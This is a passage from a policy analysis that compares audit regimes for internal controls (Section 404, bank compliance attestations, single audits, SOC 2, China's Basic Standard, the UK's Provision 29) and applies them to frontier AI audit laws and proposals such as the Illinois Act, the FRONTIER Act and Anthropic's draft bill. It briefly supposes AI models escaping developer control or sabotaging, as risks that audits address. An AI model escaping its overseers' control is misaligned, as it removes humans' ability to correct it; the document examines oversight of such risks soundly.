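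There is a less worrying explanation for part of the result. Auditors and regulators probably examine a company more closely after a breach, so they find more weaknesses. The later weaknesses could then be old ones that would have stayed hidden without the breach. The earlier audits would still have missed them, but breaches would be a poorer guide to which companies have the worst controls.

Westland (2018) estimated that an adverse Section 404 attestation is associated with about 8.5% more data breaches. Breaches occurred in only about 1.2% of the annual observations in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025), so an 8.5% increase would raise that rate to about 1.3%. A customer deciding which company to trust with personal data would learn very little from the attestation.

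Liu's study is more informative about causes because she looked for improvements in auditing that the companies had not chosen. Her 2023 draft used the PCAOB's first inspections of audit firms, which took place at different times for different firms. After an inspection, a firm's clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to suffer a breach in a given year, a reduction of about 20%. She also found that after one client of an audit firm suffered a breach, the firm's clients in other states were 0.7 points less likely to have one, a reduction of around 40%. In the published version, she used inspections that found faults in how auditors tested computer systems, and again found significantly fewer breaches among clients whose auditors improved.

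The 20% figure is only weakly statistically significant and comes mostly from small audit firms. Breaches also started to fall in the year before the inspections, so the inspections alone can't easily explain the drop. Still, a company doesn't decide when the PCAOB will inspect its auditor, so Liu's evidence is harder to dismiss than a simple comparison of companies with strong and weak controls.

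### Shared controls or bad management

One explanation for these findings is that COSO's components are shared across objectives, so a company that improves one of them for financial reporting may also improve its operations. A bank or retailer that tightens the rules on who can log in to its accounting system will often tighten them for customer records too, because the same staff manage both. An audit partner told Liu that companies find it hard to introduce controls in only the financial part of a system. Schroeder (2022) similarly describes firms making system-wide changes that strengthen both financial reporting and operating controls.

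The rival explanation is that badly run companies are weak everywhere. A careless chief executive may hire both a poor finance chief and a poor factory manager, without either one's failings causing the other's. If so, the accounts and the factory would improve together only if someone replaced the chief executive. Making the company fix its financial controls would not improve its factory.

Before-and-after comparisons deal with part of this objection. Because they follow the same company, they rule out differences that never change, such as its industry or a permanently difficult location, but not changes that affect the whole company at once. For example, a company that has just disclosed a material weakness may well bring in new managers who repair the accounts and then reorganise the warehouse. Liu's design handles this problem better, but it concerns data breaches, where the technical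 overlap with financial systems is unusually close. Her estimates of the benefit were larger at companies with more integrated computer systems, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The stronger results for computer systems and staff competence fit the shared-controls explanation, since a company's accounts and operations both depend on its systems and competent staff. But a company with incompetent accountants may also hire badly in general, so this pattern doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

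Neither explanation offers much reassurance about deliberate misconduct. McVay observes in *When Does Internal Control over Financial Reporting Curb Resource Extraction* that much of the improvement in the earlier studies comes from correcting unintentional errors. Better inventory records help a manager who wants to order the right amount of paint, but they don't stop a sales manager who wants staff to open false accounts or a technical pilot who decides not to tell the regulator about a software change.

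The studies also measure efficiency, which can conflict with safety. In the method that Cheng and colleagues used, a company scores higher if it earns the same revenue from fewer inputs. A chemical company that dismissed half its safety inspectors would cut its costs and score higher until it had a leak. Boeing's record sales in 2018 would have counted in its favour.

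## Audits that did take compliance or operations as their objective

An audit of financial controls reveals little about whether a company obeys the law or runs well, so an obvious alternative is to audit those things directly. Accountants had already audited compliance by 2003, when the SEC objected that they had not traditionally done such work. Since the 1980s they had given opinions on whether cities and universities followed the rules attached to federal grants, and in the 1990s they had checked whether American banks were obeying certain laws. Technology companies now routinely pay for audits of how well they protect their customers' data. China and the United Kingdom also have rules on operations and compliance controls, though neither requires an auditor's opinion on those controls.

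### American banks and the designated laws

The 1991 banking law, whose wording Congress probably reused in Section 404, required accountants to attest to a bank's financial reporting controls and to check whether the bank complied with "designated" laws on safety and soundness. The FDIC's rules of June 1993, which applied to banks with at least $500 million in assets, designated only the federal laws on loans to insiders, such as a bank's executives and directors, and the federal and state laws that restrict dividends.

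Both subjects suit an outside check because the rules are fairly precise. Federal law generally limits insider loans and forbids preferential terms. An accountant can add up what a director owes the bank and compare the director's interest rate with other borrowers' rates.

The accountants followed a schedule of "agreed upon procedures", which the FDIC's *Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (1997) later removed. Under such procedures, an accountant performs a fixed list of steps and reports what each one found, but gives no opinion on whether the bank obeyed the law. If an accountant examined 25 insider loans and found one above the legal limit, they would report that fact and leave the reader to decide how serious it was. The conclusion was therefore much weaker than a Section 404 auditor's opinion on whether controls are effective.

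Around the start of 1995, the FDIC proposed making the procedures less burdensome, a change that would have affected about 1,000 banks. Congress went further and repealed the duty in 1996.

The Senate Banking Committee's *Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* (1995) gives two reasons for repealing the compliance attestation: it imposed significant costs on banks, and it duplicated the work of government bank examiners. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC supported the change. The committee did not argue that accountants couldn't judge compliance.

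It also gave no figure for the cost. The best available figure is in *S. 650, the Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the FDIC's chairman, Helfer (1995). The FDIC had asked 61 banks what various rules cost them. The median cost of accountants' attestations on internal controls and compliance together was $3,000 a year, or 0.28% of net income. The same banks put the cost of detailed Truth in Lending disclosures, which explain loan terms to borrowers, at $10,000.

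By these numbers, the compliance work was cheap, but the survey was informal and included banks with as little as $4.6 million in assets, far too small for the duty to apply to them. The cost at a large bank could have been much higher. The survey also didn't separate the cost of compliance work from the cost of financial controls, so we can't tell from it how much Congress saved by repealing one requirement and keeping the other.

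The argument about duplication was stronger, because bank examiners visit regularly and can look at insider loans themselves. Helfer opposed another part of the same bill that would have let some small banks go 24 months between examinations, because longer gaps in the mid-1980s had let serious problems go undetected.

The committee kept the attestation on financial controls, even though it duplicated some of the examiners' work, because a "second review" was thought to protect the integrity of that work. There is a reasonable case for treating the two attestations differently. Examiners use a bank's accounts to judge whether it has enough capital, so they benefit when someone else has tested the controls behind those accounts, but they can check a list of loans to directors without that help.

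*House Report 104-193* (1995), from the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, describes a bill that would have repealed the financial attestation as well as the compliance one. The bill would also have exempted well-managed, well-capitalised banks from everything in that part of the law except the audit of their accounts. The committee approved it by 27 votes to 23, so the majority evidently did not see financial reporting as the one subject that accountants had to examine.

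After the repeal, managers still had to assess their own bank's compliance with the designated laws. The FDIC (2009) found that managers' reports had not always disclosed violations, and changed the rules to require a clear conclusion and public disclosure of any noncompliance. Of the 15 commenters who addressed public disclosure, 12 opposed it and three would have accepted it only for material violations. They worried that readers would mistake minor errors for a general breakdown. The FDIC replied that banks should have working controls in these areas well before they reached $500 million in assets, and that publicity would encourage managers to maintain them. But it let banks group similar violations and omit the names of the people involved.

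This suggests that a self-assessment is a poor substitute for an outside check, but the evidence is weak. The FDIC did not say how many violations managers had left out, or whether disclosure had been better when accountants performed the procedures.

### Federal grants and the Single Audit

In the same year that it repealed the banks' compliance procedures, Congress renewed a much larger compliance audit. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Single Audit Act Amendments of 1996* (1996) says the aim was to make the Single Audit Act simpler and more effective. That 1984 law lets an organisation funded by several federal programmes have one audit that covers them all. States, cities, universities and charities now generally need a single audit if they spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year.

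The audit's objective is compliance with the laws, regulations and grant conditions that apply to the money. The auditor also checks the organisation's financial statements, then selects its "major programmes" by size and risk and gives an opinion on whether it complied with the important requirements of each. A city might get a clean opinion on its housing grants and an adverse one on its school meals.

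The criteria for these audits are unusually detailed. The White House's budget office publishes a Compliance Supplement, which sets out what auditors should test in many of the largest programmes. It sorts the requirements into twelve types, such as who is eligible for benefits and what the organisation may spend the money on. Since 2019, federal agencies have generally had to choose no more than six of these types for auditors to test in each programme. Auditors in different states who examine the same programme therefore start from the same short list.

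The rules require the auditor to understand the controls over compliance and usually to test them, but not to gather enough evidence for an opinion on whether they are effective. The auditor reports any serious weaknesses and states that the report is not an opinion on the controls.

For example, suppose a school district gives free lunches to children from families below a certain income, and a supervisor is supposed to review every application. An auditor checks a random sample of 60 approved applications against the families' income records and finds that all 60 children were eligible. If 5% of the district's approvals were wrong, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample that size, so the auditor has fairly good evidence that the district mostly followed the rule.

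But the supervisor signed only 35 of the 60 applications. The clerk who processed them was careful this year, and the district complied even though its control often failed. The auditor can give a clean opinion on compliance and still report the missing reviews as a weakness. If the clerk leaves in June, the weakness may predict next year's compliance better than the clean opinion does.

A Section 404 auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on the controls over financial reporting as well as on the accounts. The single audit's emphasis on results suits an agency that has handed out money and may want some of it back. If auditors find more than $25,000 of spending that appears to break one type of requirement in a major programme, they must report it as "questioned costs". The agency can then decide whether to demand repayment.

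Single audits are a better counterexample to the SEC's argument from custom than the ethics reviews that accounting firms sold privately. By 2003, accountants doing single audits had been giving opinions on legal compliance for almost twenty years. They did so under a federal law, and the public could generally read their reports.

Many of these audits were poor, though. Federal inspectors general reviewed a sample of 208 single audits and estimated in a 2007 report that only about half of all such audits were acceptable and roughly a third were unacceptable. Common faults included failing to document tests of compliance or of the controls over it. Large audits did better than small ones. Even when auditors have a detailed list of what to test, someone has to check that they test it.

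### SOC 2 and a company's own promises

A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud computing company can't easily inspect the company's data centres, but it can ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a group of attestation services that the AICPA designed for companies that run systems for other businesses. No general law requires SOC 2 reports, but companies buy them because their customers ask for them.

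The report can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others, if any, to add. In COSO's terms these are mainly operations objectives, though privacy may also involve the law.

An independent accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the company's controls provide reasonable assurance that it will meet its "service commitments and system requirements". Service commitments are promises the company has made to customers, often in contracts. System requirements describe how the system has to work for the company to keep those promises and meet its other obligations, including legal ones. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over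 a period, often six months or a year.

Auditors assess the company against its own commitments and the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which are the same for every company. The criteria incorporate the 17 principles in COSO's 2013 framework and add more specific criteria on matters such as who can log in to a system and how staff approve changes to software. The company designs the controls that are supposed to satisfy the criteria.

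Suppose one cloud company promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. A competitor promises 99%, which allows more than 87 hours. If each has backup systems that suit its promise, both can get a clean opinion. As with COSO's airlines, a customer who reads only the opinions can't tell which service is more reliable.

SOC 2 deals with this problem by giving the reader more information. The report describes the system and the main commitments, so the hospital can see whether the company promised 99% or 99.9%. A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, including failures too minor to change the opinion. If the accountant sampled 40 departing employees and found that three could still log in a week later, the hospital can read about it. A Section 404 opinion gives shareholders far less detail.

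Because the criteria are fixed, a company can't get a clean opinion on security by promising very little. It still has to control access and watch for intrusions. But the criteria are general. They don't set a deadline for repairing a software flaw, for instance, so much depends on the company's own commitments and the accountant's judgement.

Letting a company help set its own objective works best when the people who rely on its promise can read it and refuse it. The hospital can negotiate a stricter contract or choose another supplier. Its patients can do neither, although the records are theirs. They would not normally see the report either, because accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to customers and others who understand the system. The public would be in a similar position if auditors judged AI developers only against safety rules the developers wrote themselves.

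### China's five objectives

In 2008 China's Ministry of Finance and four other government bodies issued the Basic Standard for Enterprise Internal Control, often called "China SOX". It covers much more than Section 404. Its five objectives for internal control are obeying laws and regulations, protecting assets, producing reliable financial reports and related information, operating efficiently and effectively, and achieving the company's development strategy. The first four correspond closely to COSO's categories, though the standard lists protecting assets separately.

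Managers evaluate controls across this whole range, and the board publishes a report on the results. Under audit guidelines the government issued in 2010, however, the auditor gives an opinion only on internal control over financial reporting. If the auditor notices a major defect in other controls during the work, the auditor must describe it in a separate paragraph of the audit report. The auditor doesn't have to look for such defects, and finding one doesn't change the opinion.

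China's national standard covered operations, compliance and even strategy, but the government still asked auditors for an opinion only on financial reporting. This somewhat supports the view that the other objectives are harder to audit. Strategy is an extreme case, since an auditor would need to decide whether a company's controls were helping it become, say, the largest maker of electric buses. But the Chinese rules came several years after the American ones, and the government may have copied an audit that firms already knew how to perform.

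The extra paragraph is a small addition that could matter a lot. Under the Chinese rule, KPMG would have had to consider whether the improper sales it knew about at Wells Fargo pointed to a major defect in the bank's controls, and to tell investors if it thought so. It could still have decided that the defect was not major. The rule also doesn't help with problems that a financial auditor would never come across, such as flaws in the design of Boeing's flight software.

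### The UK's Provision 29

The UK has gone furthest in asking company boards to take responsibility for all kinds of controls, without giving outside auditors a role. The UK Corporate Governance Code, published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), applies to many companies listed in London, which must explain any departure from its provisions. Under the 2018 version, boards were already expected to review all their "material" controls every year, including financial, operational and compliance controls, and to report on the review, but they did not have to say whether the controls worked.

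For financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, Provision 29 of the 2024 Code requires the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The board must also describe any controls that were not effective and what it has done or plans to do about them. The new provision also covers reporting controls, which can include controls over non-financial information.

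The board decides which controls are material. The FRC declined to publish a standard list because companies differ. Its guidance does suggest that boards consider risks to the company's survival, fraud and information technology, among other things. A water company's board might include controls over sewage spills, and a bank's board might include checks for money laundering. Two companies in the same industry could choose different lists, so their declarations will be hard to compare.

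The Code also does not require anyone outside the company to attest to the declaration. The auditor of the accounts reads the annual report and should object to statements that conflict with what the audit found, but this check is far less thorough than testing the controls. A board can choose to pay for outside assurance.

The British government had considered a regime closer to Section 404. In 2021 it consulted on a new directors' statement about financial reporting controls, with a formal auditor's opinion on that statement as one option. It preferred to let companies and their shareholders decide whether to pay for assurance, and in 2022 it left the matter to the FRC's Code. The resulting declaration covers far more than financial reporting but requires no outside check. British companies therefore avoided the extra auditors' fees that Section 404 brought, though they will still have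 to pay for their own testing.

Companies have so far only prepared for the declarations, because those whose financial year matches the calendar year will make their first as at December 31, 2026 and publish them in 2027. The number of boards that admit to a failed control will be one sign of how candid the declarations are. The American banks are a discouraging precedent. Their managers did not always disclose violations of two short lists of laws, and British boards have a broader task because they must judge everything they consider material.

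### When outsiders give an opinion

The five regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Objective | Yardstick | Who gives the conclusion | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 1993 to 1996 | Compliance | Laws on insider loans and dividends | Independent accountant | Findings from set steps, with no opinion |
| US federal grants | Compliance | Requirements listed for each programme | Independent auditor | Opinion on compliance, but not on the controls over it |
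| SOC 2 | Mainly operations | The company's commitments and the AICPA's criteria | Independent accountant | Opinion on controls |
| China | Five objectives, including strategy | The Basic Standard | Management on all five, the auditor on financial reporting | Auditor's opinion on financial reporting, with other major defects noted |
| UK Provision 29 | Operations, compliance and reporting | Material controls chosen by the board | The board | Declaration with no compulsory outside check |

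Outside auditors generally give stronger conclusions when the duties they test are specific and written down. Grant auditors have a list of requirements for each programme, and SOC 2 accountants have stated promises and published criteria. In China and the UK, where the objectives are broad, outside auditors do not have to give an opinion on anything except financial reporting.

The American banks don't fit this pattern. Their accountants had one of the shortest and clearest lists but gave no opinion, and Congress abolished even the limited work they did. A precise list makes an opinion possible but doesn't ensure anyone will want to pay for one.

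It also seems to matter whether the people who need the answer can get it without an auditor. A federal agency can't send its own staff to every school district that spends its money, and a hospital can't inspect its cloud supplier, so both depend on an auditor. Bank regulators, by contrast, already had examiners who could look at insider loans. Five regimes are too few to separate this explanation from the first, because the grant audits and SOC 2 reports have both a specific yardstick and a reader with money at stake.

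SOC 2 also shows that an accountant can test a company against its own written promise instead of a law, even when the subject is how well a system runs, as long as the promise is specific enough. The accountant's opinion then depends on how demanding the promise is. That is less of a concern in a grant audit, because the government writes the rules and the recipient can't relax them.

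## Which objectives the AI audit laws and proposals set

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant tests a company against the promises it has made to its customers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a similar check of large AI developers, based on their promises about preventing disasters. A bill introduced in Congress the same month would add another kind of review, in which licensed experts judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Neither the law nor the bill mentions COSO, so sorting their audits into operations, reporting and compliance objectives is an interpretation.

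### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Both texts rely on a "frontier AI framework", a developer's documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks from its most capable models. They define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

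California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's amended RAISE Act will require the same from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and thresholds in both laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists safety frameworks and their public disclosure among four measures that appear repeatedly in American and international rules.

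But California and New York do not require an outsider to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in either state's law. Similarly, under the UK's Provision 29, the board makes a public declaration that no outsider has to test.

### What Illinois auditors must judge

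Starting January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent third party annually to audit their compliance with Section 10. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws.

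Under Section 10, a developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These subjects include its thresholds for deciding whether a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it applies, and the risks from using its models inside the company. The developer must also describe how it protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy.

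The Act leaves developers to set their own thresholds and safeguards. A developer that chooses a lax threshold and describes it clearly has arguably complied with this part of the law. It can also change its framework during the year, as long as it publishes any materially modified version with a justification within 30 days. An auditor might therefore have to test models released in March and October against different versions of the framework.

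COSO classes a breach of a company's own policy under operations, as with the food company that set a stricter limit on teenagers' working hours than the law did. Under Section 10, however, an AI developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The Illinois audit therefore has a compliance objective in COSO's ordinary sense, even though the developer writes many of the rules.

The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The earlier, engrossed version of the bill expressly listed a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a punishable violation.

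Section 10 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith.

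The audit covers all these duties. Suppose a transparency report says that outside experts tested a model for three weeks, when they had access for only three days. The developer could still have followed its framework if the framework doesn't promise a particular length of testing. An Illinois auditor should nevertheless treat the false statement as a possible breach of Section 10. In COSO's terms, the accuracy of the report is both a reporting objective and a compliance objective, because COSO's reporting category has included non-financial reports since 2013.

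Section 15 of the Illinois Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes a death, to the state within 72 hours, but the audit covers only Section 10. The auditor would examine the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe them. However, the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported every incident on time.

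The drafters of the Illinois Act may have thought it requires audits of incident reports. Section 17 lets a developer follow a federal regime instead of the Illinois one if the state's emergency management agency designates the federal regime as equivalent. Among other conditions, the federal regime must require independent audits of incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, "those required by this Act". Read literally, the Act requires no audit of the reports themselves, so it is unclear what a federal audit would have to match.

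Illinois auditors will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. They must also describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The Act does not define "substantially" or "material." A Section 404 auditor can ask whether an error in the accounts would matter to investors, but an Illinois auditor has no comparable test for whether a skipped safety check is a material deviation.

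The first auditors may also have little to examine, because Illinois law begins requiring companies to have a framework on the same day it begins requiring them to hire an auditor. This should matter less for companies that have already been following frameworks under California's law.

### "Internal controls" in Illinois

The Illinois Act also requires the auditor's report to include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including how the developer has designated and empowered the senior people "responsible for such implementation". The Act doesn't define internal controls, and the audit clause doesn't say what "such implementation" refers to. The federal bill uses almost the same wording but refers to "implementation of such framework", which is probably close to what the Illinois drafters meant.

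An auditor could read "internal controls" in at least three ways. The first covers only the controls that keep the developer in compliance with Section 10. The second covers all controls that reduce catastrophic risk, including those that the framework doesn't mention. The third is COSO's full meaning, which would also require the auditor to examine controls unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as those over paying for office furniture. The first reading is the most natural, because the assessment is part of a report on compliance with Section 10.

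Even on that reading, the clause adds something to a compliance audit. Suppose a framework requires the head of safety to approve every release, and the auditor finds signed approvals for all six models the developer released that year. The developer complied, but the head of safety reports to the head of products, whose bonus depends on releasing models on time. The word "empowerment" gives the auditor a reason to examine that arrangement and describe it in the report, much as a grant auditor reports a weak control at a school district even when the district followed the rules.

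Unlike a Section 404 auditor, an Illinois auditor has no duty to conclude whether the controls are effective or to name a standard for judging them. The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards deal mostly with how to collect and weigh evidence, and don't establish how strong the controls over a dangerous AI model should be. An auditor could judge the controls using COSO's framework, since its five components apply to any objective, but another auditor could use a different framework and reach a different view of the same company.

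The auditor's access could also limit the assessment. The Act gives auditors a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for their work, but doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems. A document might show that the head of safety has the power to stop a release, but the auditor would have to talk to staff to find out whether anyone has felt able to use it.

### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

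Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. He developed it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was still a bill in October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill separates a compliance audit from an assessment of whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. For the compliance audit in section 4(c), "large" developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had complied with their own frameworks. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

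Much of the federal bill's wording matches the Illinois law, but its audit is narrower, covering only the framework and not the bill's other duties. The auditor would not have to check the developer's transparency reports, so a false statement about three weeks of outside testing might fall outside the audit. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but section 4(c) doesn't require the auditor to check that a framework meets them. The federal auditor would have better access than the Illinois one, with an express right to see records and systems and to speak to personnel.

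Section 5 would apply to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

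The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A natural way to apply this is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $30 billion in benefits, with a 4% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the mitigation isn't acceptable. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 2%, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes.

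Under this method, a model with the original 4% risk would also pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. The acceptable risk therefore rises with the model's expected benefits. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, how to value lives, or how a verifier should estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

A developer could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment. For example, its framework might require staff to ask each new model 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens, and allow a release if the model answers fewer than 120 correctly. If a new model gets 110 right and the developer releases it, the compliance auditor would check that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed the rule, and would find that the developer complied. The verifier would also have to judge whether the rule is adequate. If the questions leave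 out the hardest steps in making a pathogen, or if the model gets 150 right when someone rewords the questions, the verifier could find the framework inadequate.

In COSO's terms, section 4(c) has a compliance objective, because the bill would make following the framework a legal duty. Section 5 fits best under operations, where COSO puts safe operation. Congress would set the target, which is a reason to call it a compliance objective, but section 5 has no penalty for missing the acceptable level itself. Its penalties are for failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government. The main pressure to meet the level would come from the verifier's published findings and, if the danger were imminent, from the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model.

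Section 5 only partly provides a shared standard for judging operations. All verifiers would use the same definition of acceptable mitigation, but each would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of each verifier's plan adequate, and would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Two licensed verifiers might still use different tests and disagree about the same model.

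### "Material weakness" in the federal bill

Verifiers would have to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness in achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 404 audits also use the term "material weakness", and a single such weakness prevents the auditor from judging the controls effective.

The FRONTIER Act uses the term "material weakness" without defining it. By analogy with the accounting definition, it might mean a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a developer's safeguards will fall below the acceptable level unnoticed. The bill doesn't distinguish a material weakness from a deficiency or specify whether a verifier that finds a material weakness may still call the mitigation acceptable. The Commerce Department could perhaps fill these gaps when it sets the requirements for assessments.

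The distinction may matter less than it does under Section 404, because verifiers would have to report deficiencies of every kind. The Under Secretary's rules would also require a verifier to lose its licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable mitigation, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This should discourage verifiers from overlooking problems to please a client, but it could also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

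The bill would address auditors' fear of lawsuits by making licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses from a catastrophic risk, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The person suing would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

A verifier would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

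The compliance auditor, by contrast, would not send its report directly to the government. The developer would receive the report, redact it, publish it and send the redacted copy to officials. Officials could demand the full version for the adequacy assessment.

If the bill passed, the Illinois audit might never take place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party auditing, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An audit of a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue and $3 billion in recent AI spending would then cover only its framework, whereas Illinois law would also have required the auditor to consider its transparency reports and whether its public statements were true.

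### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it advocated for the Illinois law. In 2026 it gave a few congressional offices a draft of a federal bill, which Politico published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the evaluation.

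These evaluators would assess a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. In COSO's terms this is mainly an operations objective, like that of section 5 of the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify themselves. Nor would it let Commerce set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model, so they would have no official standard for judging the models and practices they assess. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

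The draft does set a threshold for the government's power to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the evaluators' judgement. An evaluator could therefore find a developer's safeguards poor while the government remained far short of having grounds to block the model.

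Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft, saying it translated ideas from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal published in June. He said it was meant to let Commerce, backed by an evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and "insufficient safeguards". That is close to an adequacy assessment, but the draft doesn't establish which safeguards would be sufficient.

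After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill's limits on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino wrote that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the revised bill allows this, states could set the missing standards, and evaluators might have to meet several different ones.

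### Proposals from researchers and the European code

Researchers had proposed both kinds of review before the American bills appeared. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues suggested that an independent party check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ, for example, in who does the review and how much of the result the company discloses. They thought reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but could also put secret information at risk, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

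The check they proposed is very similar to section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act. But if no law requires a company to follow its framework, the framework is an internal policy, so COSO would class the check under operations. Calling the check a compliance review extends "compliance" to a company's own published rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit more broadly, as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying claims is a reporting objective, while evaluating systems and practices is an operations objective, or a compliance objective when the standard is a law.

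They also proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". AAL-1 audits examine particular systems over a limited time, while AAL-4 requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion, not what the audit covers. For example, an auditor could spend a week or a year checking the same claim that outside experts tested a model. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act define what their auditors must judge, but neither has a similar scale for how sure the auditors must be.

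Under the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models generally agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so their task is closer to operations than to compliance. Developers also agree to assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it. These are the same two questions as in the FRONTIER Act, but here the developer answers them itself.

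### Which document the auditor would test

A compliance audit depends on which document counts as the developer's framework, and a company may have more than one. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Since 2023 Anthropic has also had a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its approach to extreme risks from AI.

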